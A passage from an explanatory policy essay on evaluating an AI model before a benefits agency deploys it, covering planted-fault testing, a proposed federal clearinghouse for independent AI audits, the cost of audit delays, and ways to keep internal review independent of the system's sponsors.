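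The agency shouldn't average the results of these checks, because a tool that sends medical records to an unknown server has failed even if it finds every planted fault. A tool that misses faulty access rules could still be useful for hostile files, if the agency writes that restriction into its test plan and checks the access rules another way. The agency should repeat at least the planted faults after each major update of the tool.

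### Who should choose the evaluator

A good tool can still produce a misleading report if the people running it want the system to pass. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by assessors the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, since government bodies such as NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute also test models. But these bodies can't examine every product an agency might buy, and a supplier can usually decide which of its private assessments to show a customer.

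Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with cars, medicines and company accounts, which are normally checked independently. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms and assign them to audits. AI companies could opt in to a fee system that funds the audits. Auditors would then have much less reason to please a company, because it couldn't choose a more lenient firm next time. Garcia and Siegel Singh favour private auditors under federal oversight partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

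The opt-in fees are the weakest part of the proposal because a company that expects a bad result has a reason to stay out. Large buyers such as the federal government could reduce this problem by refusing to buy models without an audit. The clearinghouse would also need safeguards of its own, since political pressure on federal agencies could affect the choice of auditors too.

The main objections are cost and delay. OMB tells agencies to cut bureaucratic bottlenecks and keep risk management in proportion to the risk. If a model changes every month, the audited version could also be out of date before a three-month audit ends. At the benefits agency, the current human process sends about 1,500 needless letters a year, and the first version of the assistant would send about 200. A three-month delay would therefore mean roughly 325 extra needless letters, which would cost $13,000 at $40 each.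 If the audit cost $150,000, the total would be $163,000, and the audit would have to prevent 17 disclosures at $10,000 each to pay for itself in money alone.

That is possible, because the tests so far can't rule out 150 disclosures a year, but it is far from certain. A two-week check of the access rules by an outside specialist might prevent most of the same disclosures for much less money. A long audit is easier to justify for a system that helps select military targets, where a mistake could cost far more than $10,000 and be irreversible. The urgency may also be greater, and the two sides disagree most about this.

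OMB's internal reviewer is a cheaper compromise who knows the agency's work and can start at once, but may report to the same leaders who want the system launched. The benefits agency could strengthen the review by letting its inspector general choose the reviewer, keeping the final test cases from the developers and the vendor, and paying any outside evaluator the same fee whether the assistant passes or fails. An outside firm could then repeat a random tenth of the tests. If the failure rate it found differed from the agency's by more than chance would explain, the agency would have to find out why before anyone signed.
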